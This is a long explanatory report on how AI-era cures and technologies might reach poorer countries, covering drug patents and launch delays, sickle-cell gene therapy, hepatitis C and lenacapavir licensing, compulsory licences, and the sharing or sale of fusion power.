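A cure that AI helps to find in the 2030s may face different rules. GLOBE ends in March 2032, about four years before Anthropic could be pricing its first muscular dystrophy drug, so a permanent law would matter more. Cybil Roehrenbeck, a lawyer quoted in *5 pharma policy fights to watch in the next Congress* (Bilodeau, 2026), expects the White House and the new Democratic majority to work together on one. Its effect on poorer countries would depend heavily on which countries Congress chose for comparison and whether it adjusted for income.

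### How long new drugs take to arrive

A company may stay out of a country even when there is no danger that a low price there will spread to other countries. To sell a treatment, it has to win approval from the country's regulator, set up distribution, inform doctors and persuade insurers or the health service to pay. The cost of this is much the same whether the country has 20,000 patients or two million. Suppose it is $15 million, and the treatment costs $500 to make and could sell for $1,000. A country with 20,000 patients would bring in $10 million after production costs, so the company would lose $5 million by entering. It would stay out, and all 20,000 would go without the treatment even though they could pay the $1,000.

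Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016), in *Patents and the global diffusion of new drugs*, used this reasoning to study when drugs reach different countries. In their model, a company enters a country once the profits it expects over the rest of the patent's life at least equal the cost of entry. They followed 642 drugs first sold between 1983 and 2002 and recorded when each went on sale in up to 76 countries, whether from the original company or a maker of copies.

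The average high-income country got a quarter of the new drugs within two years, while the average low-income country took nine years to get a quarter. Half of the drugs reached no more than 18 countries during the study. Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug with peak US sales of more than $1 billion a year, went on sale in Egypt twelve years after its US approval. More useful drugs spread further. Of the drugs that the FDA had approved, 54% reached the average country within ten years, compared with 19% of the rest.

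Cockburn and colleagues compared how long new drugs took to go on sale in countries with different laws, allowing for differences in income, population and the type of drug. Moving from no patents on drugs themselves to patents of at least 18 years cut the delay by about 55%. Patents of 12 years or less made little difference, because companies apply for a patent about ten years before a drug wins approval. Strict price controls lengthened the delay by about 25%. That estimate rose to more than 80% under another method, which allowed for governments not choosing their policies at random, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

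These results count against the view that weak patents help poor patients. The effect of patents was as strong in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones. Without a patent, the original company may decide that a small market isn't worth entering. A company that makes copies may stay out too, because it faces most of the same entry costs and would soon have competitors.

But the study measured whether a drug was on sale, not whether patients could afford it. A drug would count as available even if only one private pharmacy in the capital sold it, at the US price. Cockburn and colleagues cite research by Margaret Kyle and Yi Qian that partly answers this objection. It found that patented drugs sold in larger quantities than unpatented ones and cost only modestly more, with a smaller price difference in poorer countries. Cockburn and colleagues also cite a study that found patents raised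 prices in India by 3–6%, although price controls may have kept the increase small.

Stronger patents can also do less to speed up launches than they could in the 1990s, because most countries have since adopted twenty-year drug patents under World Trade Organization rules. Governments can speed up launches in other ways. In the study, drugs arrived sooner in countries that had adopted the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines and had a national list of drugs for public health services to supply.

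More recent evidence on cancer suggests that much of the problem remains after patents expire. In a survey published in 2021, Adam Fundytus and colleagues asked 948 cancer doctors in 82 countries which medicines they most needed. Of the 20 medicines chosen most often, 13 were on the US market before 2000. Depending on the medicine, 68% to 94% of doctors in high-income countries said it was available to everyone who needed it, compared with 9% to 54% in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

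Many of these medicines are old enough for anyone to copy, so patents cannot explain the whole gap. Some patients have to pay the full price themselves, supplies can be unreliable, and patients also need a diagnosis and a hospital that can give the drug safely. A new cancer cure would face the same obstacles even if its owner sold it at the cost of manufacture. The survey relied on doctors' impressions instead of pharmacy records, but faulty impressions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

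### Gene therapy for sickle-cell disease

Sickle-cell disease shows what can happen when most patients live where few people can afford a cure. The inherited condition bends red blood cells into crescents that block small blood vessels, causing severe pain, organ damage and early death. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates that nearly eight million people had it in 2021. More than three-quarters of the babies born with it that year were in sub-Saharan Africa. The United States has about 100,000 patients.

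In December 2023, the FDA approved two gene therapies for sickle cell disease. Vertex, a US company, priced Casgevy at $2.2 million per patient, and Bluebird bio priced Lyfgenia at $3.1 million. In the Casgevy trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Researchers don't yet know whether the benefit lasts a lifetime, but for many patients Casgevy is the closest thing to a cure that doesn't require a donor.

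During Casgevy's first two years on the market, Vertex concentrated on North America, Europe and the Gulf states. Sickle-cell disease, which Casgevy treats, is common in parts of Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, and their governments can pay for the treatment. Nigeria, where more babies are born with the disease than in any other country, was not one of Vertex's markets.

The cost of providing the treatment explains this better than resale or reference pricing does. Doctors collect stem cells from the patient's blood and send them to a specialised factory, where technicians edit a gene so that the cells produce a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth. The patient then needs strong chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow, followed by several weeks in hospital while the edited cells take hold. Resale is not a concern because Vertex makes each dose from the patient's own cells, so nobody else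 can use it. As for reference pricing, Nigeria's price would not count towards the US target price because of the income floor, and GLOBE excludes certain gene therapies.

Even if Vertex gave up all its profit, few African health services could afford that for many people. Tiered pricing doesn't work here because each course costs more to make and give than patients in poor countries can pay. A single injection that edited the cells inside the body could lower the cost enough for tiered pricing to work. In 2019, the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation announced that they would each put at least $100 million into affordable gene-based cures for sickle-cell disease and HIV.

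Hydroxyurea, a cheap old cancer pill with no patent, more than halved the rate of painful sickle cell crises among children in a trial in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya and Uganda. Many African patients still do not get it, so a free licence for Casgevy probably would not do much for them soon. It could help later, as hospitals improve and manufacturing gets cheaper.

### What the profits pay for

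The strongest reason to let companies sell cures at high prices is that the profits pay for research, which investors must fund years before they know whether a drug works. The $49.5 billion the company earns from the rich country in the example would pay for more than 70 cancer drug trial programmes at the average cost of $670.8 million. Profit also gives a company a reason to build factories. At $1,000 a course, the company makes another $500 in profit for every extra patient it supplies in the poor country, whereas it would lose $500 on each course it gave away.

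High drug prices usually end when the patent expires. A patent lasts twenty years from application, and approval takes about ten of them, which leaves roughly ten years of sales without copies. The FDA found in 2019 that prices fell by more than 95% once six or more companies were selling copies of a drug. Prices fall less for antibodies and other medicines that are harder to copy, and ten years is too long for someone with advanced cancer to wait. But a cure can stay in use for a century, so most of the people it helps may be born after the patent expires.

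William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create for society. Consumers get most of the rest through lower prices and better products. He based this on profits and productivity in US businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. The figure is an average, and drug companies probably keep more than most because their patents are unusually effective. Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated that the developers of HIV drugs keep about 5%.

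A company's profits are therefore a poor guide to whether the rest of society gained from its drug. If innovators keep so little of the value, they may do too little research, which is a reason to reward them more but does not settle who should pay. A company could keep 2% of a cure's value over a century even if patients in poor countries got nothing from it for the first ten years. Cockburn and colleagues note that for many drugs, patents in low-income countries add little incentive to do research, because those countries are a small part of the world market. Drugs for diseases found mainly in poor countries are an important exception.

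Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, economists at the University of Chicago, estimated in 2006 that a cancer cure would be worth about $50 trillion to current and future Americans. They valued a permanent 1% cut in US cancer deaths at nearly $500 billion, which may be a more useful figure for judging any one treatment. A company that kept 2% of that would earn about $10 billion, roughly fifteen times the average cost of trials. Few single drugs would save that many lives, and trials are only part of the cost of research. Still, this suggests that a major cure could repay its investors from American sales alone.

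Murphy and Topel based their estimates on what people will pay for a lower risk of death, which economists infer partly from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. People with less money pay less for the same reduction in risk, even if they value their lives just as much. The $50 trillion covers only people in the United States. Adding the rest of the world by the same method would raise the total, but a life saved in Malawi would count for far less than one saved in Massachusetts.

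In the pricing example, too, curing the million people in the rich country is worth $50 billion when measured by what patients can pay, while curing the ten million in the poor country is worth $10 billion. That measure is right for predicting what a company will do, since it can only pay for trials and factories with money it receives, but it is much harder to defend as a measure of how much good the cure does.

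Economists sometimes correct for this by assuming that losing a given share of income hurts a rich person and a poor person equally. If the rich patients earn $80,000 a year and the poor ones $1,600, each can pay at most 62.5% of a year's income. On that assumption, the cure is worth the same to every patient, and treating the poor country does ten times as much good as treating the rich one.

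## Licensing a cure to other manufacturers

A company that does not want to sell its drug in a poor country can let another firm do so under a voluntary licence, and that firm pays to register and distribute the drug. If several firms hold licences, competition pushes the price towards the cost of manufacture. The company gives up little profit by licensing the drug in the poorest countries.

The closest precedent for a cancer cure is the cure for hepatitis C. The virus infects 50 million people and kills 244,000 a year, mainly through liver cancer and liver scarring, according to *Number of people treated for hepatitis C virus infection in 2014-2023* (Razavi, Waked and colleagues, 2025). Newer pills cure more than 95% of patients in 8 to 12 weeks, with few side effects. The most important, sofosbuvir, went on sale in the United States in December 2013. Its owner, the US company Gilead, charged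 about $84,000 there for 12 weeks of treatment and proposed $900 for certain poorer countries, according to *A Public Health Approach to Hepatitis C Control*.

### The terms of a voluntary licence

In September 2014, Gilead began licensing sofosbuvir and a partner drug, ledipasvir, to generic manufacturers, companies that make copies of other firms' drugs. Gilead's *Chronic Hepatitis C Treatment Expansion* (2015) lists 11 of them, all Indian, and says that they could set their own prices. The standard contract, Gilead's publicly available *License Agreement* (2014), allowed the manufacturers to make the drugs only in India and sell them in 91 countries. These included India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, North Korea and Cuba, but not China, Brazil or Russia. In return, the manufacturers paid Gilead 7% of their net sales.

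Gilead also had to offer each manufacturer enough know-how to produce the drugs at commercial scale. The know-how consisted of a description of the manufacturing process, data on how long the product stays stable, methods for testing it, and a discussion of impurities. Gilead owed no further help after this one transfer. A manufacturer that found a better process had to report it to Gilead and let Gilead use it for free.

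Many of the other terms aimed to keep cheap pills out of higher-priced markets. The licensed pills had to differ from Gilead's in colour, shape and name. Manufacturers had to give Gilead six months' notice before their first sale in each country, and report every quarter how much they had sold and where. If Gilead reasonably believed that large quantities were leaking out of a country, it could stop sales there, except to patients who had already started treatment. If pills turned up outside the 91 countries, Gilead could end the licence with 30 days' notice, even if the manufacturer was not at fault.

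The price gap explains why Gilead was so careful. By 2020, a generic course that met international quality standards cost as little as $60. The royalty on that would be at most $4.20, so Gilead would need the royalties from at least 20,000 courses to make up for one lost US sale at the launch price.

### Egypt, Malaysia and the countries left out

Egypt had about 5.6 million people infected with hepatitis C at the start of 2016. The price of a three-month course of treatment there fell from $900 in 2014 to less than $200 in 2016, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in Infection Control Today. WHO (2021) put the price of a course at less than $50 with an Egyptian-made pill that combines sofosbuvir and daclatasvir, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug.

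In 2018, the Egyptian government set out to test all 62.5 million adults within a year and pay to treat everyone with the virus. By mid-2019, it had screened nearly 50 million adults and 9 million children. More than 1.5 million people had started treatment, nearly 92% of those with a confirmed infection. Pills for 1.5 million people would cost $75 million at $50 per person, compared with $126 billion at Gilead's US launch price.

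Gilead's licence was only part of the reason for Egypt's low price. After campaigners filed objections, Egypt rejected some of the key patent applications for sofosbuvir, which made it easier for local companies to produce copies. Egypt's case is therefore better evidence of the effects of cheap generics than of licensing.

Gilead had extended its licence to 105 countries by 2018 but still left out many upper-middle-income countries, including Brazil, China, Colombia, Mexico, Russia and Turkey. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had warned in *Gileads HCV treatment restrictions* (2015) that about 49 million infected people lived in middle-income countries where nobody could sell the generics. That figure was probably too high, because it included 30 million people in China, and WHO later estimated 7.6 million there. Using WHO's figure for China lowers the total to about 27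 million, still over 40% of the people infected worldwide at the time.

Some of the excluded countries found other ways to lower the price. In Brazil, a group of local companies and a government laboratory developed their own sofosbuvir and offered it for a quarter of Gilead's price. Gilead then cut its own price. Australia, a rich country that no such licence would cover, agreed to pay a fixed sum of about A$1 billion over five years for as many courses as it needed, so treating another patient added nothing to its drug bill.

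In 2017, Malaysia became the first country to issue a compulsory licence for sofosbuvir, allowing local companies to make the drug or import generic versions. WHO gives the earlier price of Gilead's product in Malaysia as $11,200, but describes this as the price of a full course in one place and of 28 days' treatment in another. By mid-2020, a generic supplier was charging less than $100 a course. WHO reports that Gilead added Malaysia to its voluntary licence after the government acted, which suggests that a compulsory licence can also serve as a bargaining tool.

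The table compares five countries, using WHO's estimates of infections around 2016 and Razavi and colleagues' estimates of how many people took the new drugs by the end of 2023. The shares are rough, partly because some people were treated before the infection estimates.

| Country | Access to generic sofosbuvir | People infected | People treated | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Voluntary licence and local production | 5.6 million | 3.5 million | 62% |
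| India | Voluntary licence | 6 million | 706,000 | 12% |
| Malaysia | Compulsory licence, then voluntary licence | 382,000 | 22,400 | 6% |
| Brazil | No licence; some local production | 1.1 million | 180,000 | 16% |
| China | No licence | 7.6 million | 406,000 | 5% |

Low prices were not enough to get patients treated. India had some of the lowest prices in the world, at around $39 a course, but it treated a smaller share of its patients than Brazil, which paid Gilead at least $1,148. Most people with hepatitis C do not know they have it, and Egypt did so well because it went looking for them. Health services also have to pay for the drugs. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 91% of 160 countries had registered at least one hepatitis C treatment, but only two-thirds subsidised it. Among low- and middle-income countries, just over half did.

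By the end of 2023, about 12.7 million people worldwide had taken the new drugs, or 21% of those infected when the drugs came out. More than a quarter of the people treated were in Egypt.

### The Medicines Patent Pool

Gilead negotiated its hepatitis C licences directly with each manufacturer. An owner can instead sign one agreement with the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed non-profit that began work in 2010. The pool issues sublicences to manufacturers that meet its quality requirements. This saves the owner and the manufacturers from negotiating dozens of contracts. It also helps firms that want to combine drugs from different owners in one pill. The pool cannot force an owner to take part, and the owner still has to agree to the list of countries covered.

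Bristol Myers Squibb licensed daclatasvir through the pool for 112 countries. By March 2020, the pool's manufacturers had distributed more than 950,000 courses in 28 countries, with most sales in India and Pakistan. AbbVie licensed its own hepatitis C treatment through the pool for 96 countries but left out India. According to WHO, this discouraged Indian manufacturers, who could not sell the drug in their large home market. Only one manufacturer had taken a sublicence by 2020, and no generic version had WHO's quality approval. A licence that covers many countries can therefore do little for them if it excludes the market that would make production worthwhile.

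*Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024) measured the pool's effects using data on drugs for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis. When a patent entered the pool, licensing to generic manufacturers rose immediately and sharply. The number of manufacturers that entered a market and the quantities they sold rose much less. Galasso and Schankerman attribute the difference to how the pool bundles countries. A manufacturer that wants to sell in Kenya also gets the right to sell in dozens of other countries, many of which it never plans to enter. The study suggests that sales are a much better measure of access than the number of countries a licence covers, which owners and campaigners often cite.

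### How much licences increased treatment

Simmons, Cooke and Miraldo (2019), in *Effect of voluntary licences for hepatitis C medicines on access to treatment*, followed 35 low- and middle-income countries from 2004 to 2016, of which 19 had a voluntary licence for hepatitis C drugs and 16 did not. For each country and year, they calculated how many people had treatment per 1,000 ever diagnosed. They then used difference in differences, which subtracts the change in the unlicensed countries from the change in the licensed ones. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally, such as growing awareness of the disease.

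After adjusting for other differences between the countries, licences increased the number of people treated each year by 53.6 per 1,000 diagnosed (95% confidence interval 25.8 to 81.5). In a country with 100,000 diagnosed patients, the central estimate would mean about 5,400 more people treated each year. The effect was largest in the second year after a licence began.

The method assumes that, without the licences, treatment would have followed the same trend in both groups of countries. This may not be true, because the drug companies chose which countries to license and mostly left out richer ones. The data also stop in 2016, before Egypt's mass screening and the lowest prices. Still, the effect is large enough that modest differences between the groups probably can't explain all of it.

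*TRIPS to Where?*, a review of research on medicine licensing, cites Simmons and colleagues' work as the only known retrospective study of how licences affected treatment. The review also describes a model by Morin and colleagues, which predicted that the pool's daclatasvir licence would lead to 428,244 more people being treated and 4,070 fewer deaths between 2015 and 2026. For the HIV drug dolutegravir, the model predicted about 152,000 fewer deaths between 2017 and 2032. These forecasts have wide ranges, with the estimate of deaths avoided for daclatasvir running from 225 to 6,323.

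### Lenacapavir and the 2026 rollout

Gilead moved earlier with lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that is almost 100% effective at preventing HIV. It granted royalty-free licenses to six manufacturers in India, Egypt and Pakistan in October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention. Gilead's US price for prevention is $28,218 a year, while the generic manufacturers have agreed to charge $40. MSF (2025) cites research that puts the production cost at less than $100 a year and suggests that it could fall to about $40 at large scale.

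Donors helped bring the price down that far from the start. Health Policy Watch's *Support for Indian Manufacturers to Produce Cheap Generics of HIV 'Miracle' Drug* reports that the Gates Foundation offered the Indian company Hetero upfront funding and volume guarantees, which protect a manufacturer that builds up production before it has firm orders. Unitaid, an international health agency, and two partners gave money and technical and regulatory help to another Indian company, Dr Reddy's.

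The FDA approved the Dr Reddy's version only 16 months after it approved Gilead's, according to Cullinan's *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (2026). The approval is tentative, so Dr Reddy's cannot sell the drug in the United States while Gilead's patents last, but international buyers can rely on the approval as evidence of quality. The first generic doses reached Zambia in November 2026, a year after Gilead's product arrived in the region. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced that Uganda would receive a delivery within days and Zimbabwe in early 2027.

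Gilead has promised to supply its own lenacapavir at no profit until the generic manufacturers can meet demand, and more than 125,000 people in Africa had started on the drug by early November. But demand far exceeds what Gilead supplies, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026). The licences therefore affect how much of the drug is available as well as its price.

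People starting lenacapavir also take tablets at first, because the injected drug needs time to build up in the body. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that a lack of these tablets could undermine the generic injection. A licence for a treatment with several parts is of limited use until manufacturers can supply all of them.

The licence covers 120 countries. Velasquez (2025), in *A Revolution in HIV/AIDS Treatment*, objects that it excludes too many others from the $40 price. For example, it leaves out Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, although volunteers in all four took part in Gilead's trials. Gilead can hope to sell at a profit in these countries, as it did with sofosbuvir. The owner of a cancer cure would have the same reason to exclude them.

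A cancer cure might also lack the donors that made lenacapavir cheap so quickly. The Global Fund buys medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but no fund of similar size buys cancer drugs for poor countries. Generic hepatitis C drugs fell below $100 a course with little donor money, but that took several years.

### Compulsory licences

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) 1994 agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, allows any member government to issue compulsory licences, provided that the patent owner receives adequate payment. Whoever wants to use the patent must normally first try to get a voluntary licence on reasonable terms. They can skip this step in a national emergency or for public, non-commercial use, such as treating patients in state hospitals. In the 2001 Doha Declaration, WTO members confirmed that governments can choose their own grounds for a compulsory licence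 and do not need an emergency.

Governments have already let other manufacturers make patented cancer drugs. In 2012, India's patent office let the local company Natco make sorafenib, a pill for liver and kidney cancer patented by the German company Bayer. Natco charged about $175 a month, compared with Bayer's $5,500, and paid Bayer a royalty of 6%, which an appeal board later raised to 7%. Thailand issued compulsory licences for several cancer drugs in 2008.

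Governments rarely issue such licences, partly because drug companies and other governments may retaliate. After Thailand licensed HIV and heart drugs in 2006 and 2007, the US company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines there. The United States also put Thailand on a list of countries whose protection of intellectual property it considered especially weak. A small country that depends on the US market may decide that licensing one drug is not worth a dispute.

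#### Exporting under a compulsory licence

A country with no factory that can make the drug has to import it, but TRIPS originally required that drugs made under a compulsory licence go mainly to the manufacturer's home market. WTO members agreed on an exception in 2003 and made it permanent in 2017. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much, and the exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to make that amount. The manufacturer has to mark the product to help prevent its diversion to other markets.

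The exception led to shipments of only one drug in its first twenty years. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted an HIV medicine from the Canadian company Apotex. The first batch left Canada in September 2008, and the whole order was enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Apotex said it would not repeat the process unless Canada simplified its law.

Critics blame the paperwork and the need for a new licence for each order. The system's defenders reply that countries had little need for it, because India did not grant patents on drugs themselves until 2005 and its companies could freely export copies of older drugs. This defence is weaker for a new cure, which its owner would probably patent in India.

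Gilead's hepatitis C contract allowed an Indian manufacturer to supply a country outside the licensed territory if that country had issued a compulsory licence for imports. The manufacturer did not also need a compulsory licence from the Indian government, because it already had Gilead's permission to produce in India. A similar clause in the licence for a cancer cure would give excluded countries a supplier that already had the know-how, and it would cost the owner little unless those countries used it.

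#### The 2022 decision on COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend most intellectual property rules for COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. Their proposal covered trade secrets as well as patents. The United States supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, while the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom resisted.

The decision members reached in June 2022 was much narrower. For five years, developing countries may license COVID-19 vaccine patents without first negotiating with the owner, and manufacturers may export any share of what they make to other eligible countries. The decision does not cover treatments or tests, or require anyone to hand over trade secrets. No government appears to have used it. By June 2022 the shortage had ended, and the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, had stopped making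 its main COVID-19 vaccine six months earlier because it had too few orders.

### Whether patents or know-how were the obstacle

Drug companies argued throughout the pandemic that patents were not holding back vaccine production. Moderna, a US company, promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other firm brought a copy of its vaccine to market. The vaccine delivers genetic instructions called mRNA inside tiny fatty particles, and few firms knew how to make these reliably at scale. Materials were also scarce. By contrast, AstraZeneca gave the Serum Institute a licence and the know-how for its vaccine, and Serum had produced more than a billion doses by the end of 2021.

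Supporters of the waiver thought Moderna's promise was too limited. It did not cover patents that other companies held on parts of the technology, and it would lapse when the pandemic ended, so a manufacturer could invest in a factory and then face a lawsuit. Moderna also declined to teach others its process. Afrigen, a South African company working with WHO, used published information to make a laboratory-scale copy of the vaccine by early 2022. Afrigen's supporters argue that it could have moved much faster with Moderna's help, and that patent owners who call know-how the real obstacle are often withholding that know-how themselves.

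How much patents hold back other manufacturers depends a lot on the product. For sofosbuvir, they were a major obstacle. Companies in Egypt and Brazil developed their own versions, while Russia, where patents and other legal protections kept generics out, was still paying $1,099 for 28 days of the drug in 2020. For mRNA vaccines, removing the patents would probably have done little in the first year, since new manufacturers would still have had to work out the process and build the plants. A government can order a patent owner to allow copies, but it is much harder to make the owner's engineers teach someone how to produce them, especially when the engineers work in another country.

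### Which cancer treatments other firms could copy

Pills are the easiest cancer treatments to license. Daraxonrasib, the new pancreatic cancer drug, is a pill, and an experienced generic manufacturer could probably make it from the kind of documents Gilead gave its licensees. The Medicines Patent Pool signed its first licence for a cancer drug in 2022, for nilotinib, a leukaemia pill from the Swiss company Novartis. That was 15 years after the FDA approved nilotinib, whereas Gilead licensed lenacapavir for HIV prevention before it was approved for that use. The owner of a new cancer pill could shorten the delay by choosing licensees during trials.

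Even with a cheap pill, a cancer programme would be harder to run than Egypt's hepatitis C campaign. Manufacturers sell rapid hepatitis C tests for $1 to $8 each, and a nurse can use one in a village. Diagnosing most cancers requires a scan and a tissue sample, and many newer drugs also require a genetic test to show which patients will benefit.

Antibody drugs, such as the lung cancer drug tarlatamab, are harder to copy because they are made in living cells. A licensee could make one much sooner if the owner supplied the cells and trained its staff. Without that help, a manufacturer would have to develop its own cells and then show regulators that its product closely matched the original.

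Cell therapies are even harder for a licensee to make. In the best-known kind, CAR-T, technicians take immune cells from a patient with blood cancer, alter them to attack the cancer, and return them to the patient. As with the sickle-cell therapy Casgevy, each patient needs a separate batch, so a manufacturer can't bring down the cost by making millions of identical doses. A licensee would need specialised laboratories close to hospitals that can manage dangerous side effects. Some middle-income countries can do this. In 2023, India approved a CAR-T treatment that a local company had developed with researchers in Mumbai, and it costs roughly a tenth of what CAR-T costs in the US. But the company spent years building its own expertise.

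Personalised cancer vaccines combine several of these difficulties. Moderna and its partner Merck have been testing one in which technicians read the genes of a patient's tumour, software selects up to 34 mutations, and a factory makes mRNA that trains the immune system to recognise them. Each patient's vaccine is different, so there is no single formula to license. The owner could share the software at almost no cost, but a licensee would also need gene sequencing and a factory that can produce thousands of tiny batches quickly. The owner might find it easier to make the vaccines itself from genetic data sent by foreign hospitals and ship them back, but those hospitals' countries would then depend on the owner for every dose.

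## Selling and sharing fusion power

Most planned fusion plants would fuse two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, at more than 100 million degrees Celsius. The reaction produces helium, a fast-moving neutron and heat, which the plant would use to make electricity. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it must not touch the reactor walls. The tokamak, the most studied kind of reactor, uses magnets to hold the plasma inside a ring-shaped chamber.

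Another country could receive research results, a finished fusion plant, or the ability to build its own plants, but getting one of these does not automatically bring the others.

### Where fusion stands in late 2026

Physicists measure progress by Q, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that heats the fuel. Only the US National Ignition Facility, which heats its fuel with lasers, has passed Q = 1. It first did so in December 2022, when fusion released 3.15 megajoules after the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power plant needs a much higher Q.

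Commonwealth Fusion Systems of Massachusetts, the best-funded private fusion company, has raised $4 billion, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026). It is assembling SPARC, a test tokamak designed to exceed Q = 10. In August it expected to start SPARC "in coming months", according to its blog post *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Its first power plant, ARC, should deliver about 400 megawatts (MW) to the grid in Virginia in the early 2030s. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that outside researchers want to see results from a working reactor before they trust the predictions for ARC.

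Its rival Helion has promised Microsoft 50 MW by 2028 and has state licences to build the plant. However, it has published no peer-reviewed papers showing how its reactor works (Paleja, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*). In September, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on its dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI invested $375 million in Helion in 2021.

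China's next machine, BEST, is more than half assembled in Hefei. Its builders plan to finish at the end of 2027 and demonstrate electricity generation around 2030, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026).

The largest public project is ITER, a tokamak that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. Seven of the nine sections of its reactor chamber are in place, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (罗, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. ITER will never generate electricity. Under its 2024 schedule, it will start research in 2034 and use its full fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039. Even if the private companies are five years late, they will have sold power before then.

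### What AI contributes

AI has helped most visibly with controlling the plasma, which can become unstable within thousandths of a second. In 2022, Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a controller by trial and error in a simulator and used it to run a real tokamak in Lausanne. The controller adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second to hold the plasma in different shapes. In 2024, a team led from Princeton trained a system that predicted one common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and changed the settings to avoid it.

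AI also speeds up design, because a model trained on slow physics simulations can approximate their results much faster. DeepMind began working with Commonwealth in 2025 to plan how to run SPARC. They use TORAX, a plasma simulator that DeepMind had already released for anyone to download. Materials researchers use similar methods to choose alloys that might survive years of neutron damage.

Those alloys still need to be tested under fusion neutrons, but no existing facility produces as many as a power plant would, and one designed to come close is still under construction in Spain. Neutron testing could therefore slow AI-designed reactors much as clinical trials slow AI-designed drugs. The control results predate the models of 2026, which may contribute far more to design.

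### Sharing research results

ITER has the most detailed rules for sharing fusion research between governments. Its members agreed on them in a 2006 treaty (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006).

Suppose an Indian company invents a better way to weld the reactor chamber while working on ITER. The company or the Indian government can own the invention in every country. India must then give the other six members a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. If a South Korean company wants to use the weld in a commercial plant, India has to offer South Korea a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. India can charge for this licence but can't refuse it to a member that accepts those terms.

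The rules are weaker for what a company already knew before it worked on ITER. The company keeps its earlier inventions. Other members can use the patented ones needed for ITER in public research for free, but they have no such right to trade secrets and know-how. The ITER organisation gets confidential know-how for building and repairing the machine, but for the members' own research programmes, the company must only make its "best efforts" to license the know-how or sell the finished part. The treaty also protects only documented know-how, so it does little to pass on what a welder has learned by practice.

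The seven members contain about half the world's people, but none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. A Kenyan company that wanted to use the weld would need a licence under rules that all seven members must agree on, so any member can veto those rules. Kenyan scientists can still read the results, because any member may publish information from the project for non-commercial use. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes the database of inventions and licences that the members keep.

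The ITER treaty does not cover what Commonwealth Fusion Systems or Helion discovers with its own money. As private companies move ahead of ITER, the most valuable knowledge will increasingly fall outside the treaty's sharing rules.

#### China's offer and US policy

In November 2025, China opened several of its fusion machines to foreign scientists, with BEST to follow once it is finished. Researchers from more than ten countries signed the Hefei Fusion Declaration, which calls for "more pragmatic, intimate and transparent international collaboration" (Zhu, *China launches intl program for fusion energy research*, 2025). A researcher at the Hefei institute argued in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, that closing off the technology helps nobody (人民日报, *实现1亿度燃烧！“人造太阳”何以照进现实*, 2026).

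According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Hefei Launches International Program to Advance Burning Plasma Fusion Research* (2025), the offer gives foreign scientists experience and data, while China hopes to attract some of the world's best researchers. But letting scientists use a machine does not give them permission to build one. China has also prepared to sell fusion power by setting up a state-owned company in July 2025, with 15 billion yuan (about $2 billion), to commercialise the technology.

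The United States relies more on private companies. The Energy Department pays some of them for reaching agreed milestones. It started in 2023 with $46 million for eight companies, about 1% of what Commonwealth alone has raised. Regulators treat fusion machines like particle accelerators instead of fission reactors, a policy that Congress endorsed in 2024. In 2023, the Biden administration announced a plan to cooperate with 35 countries on research, supply chains and safety rules, but the companies decide whether to license the technology they own.

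These companies publish a lot when it helps them. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. Engineers in any country can read them, and they also help persuade investors. But physics papers do not explain how to manufacture the magnets. Commonwealth has tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets, and one of its engineers told Shankland that they all perform almost identically. A foreign manufacturer with the papers, or even the patents, would still have to learn how to achieve that consistency.

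Chinese and American policies differ less in practice than the rhetoric suggests. Both countries share a lot of science and keep most of the industrial knowledge at home. China's offer is better for a physicist who needs a machine to work on, but neither country has promised poorer countries a plant or a licence.

### Buying a finished plant

Exports of fission reactors, which split heavy atoms, are the closest precedent for selling fusion plants. In 2010, Russia agreed to build four reactors at Akkuyu, Turkey, with a total capacity of 4,800 MW. The project uses a build-own-operate contract, which means the supplier pays for the plant, owns it and sells the electricity. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, must keep at least 51% of the project, which the two governments originally expected to cost about $20 billion.

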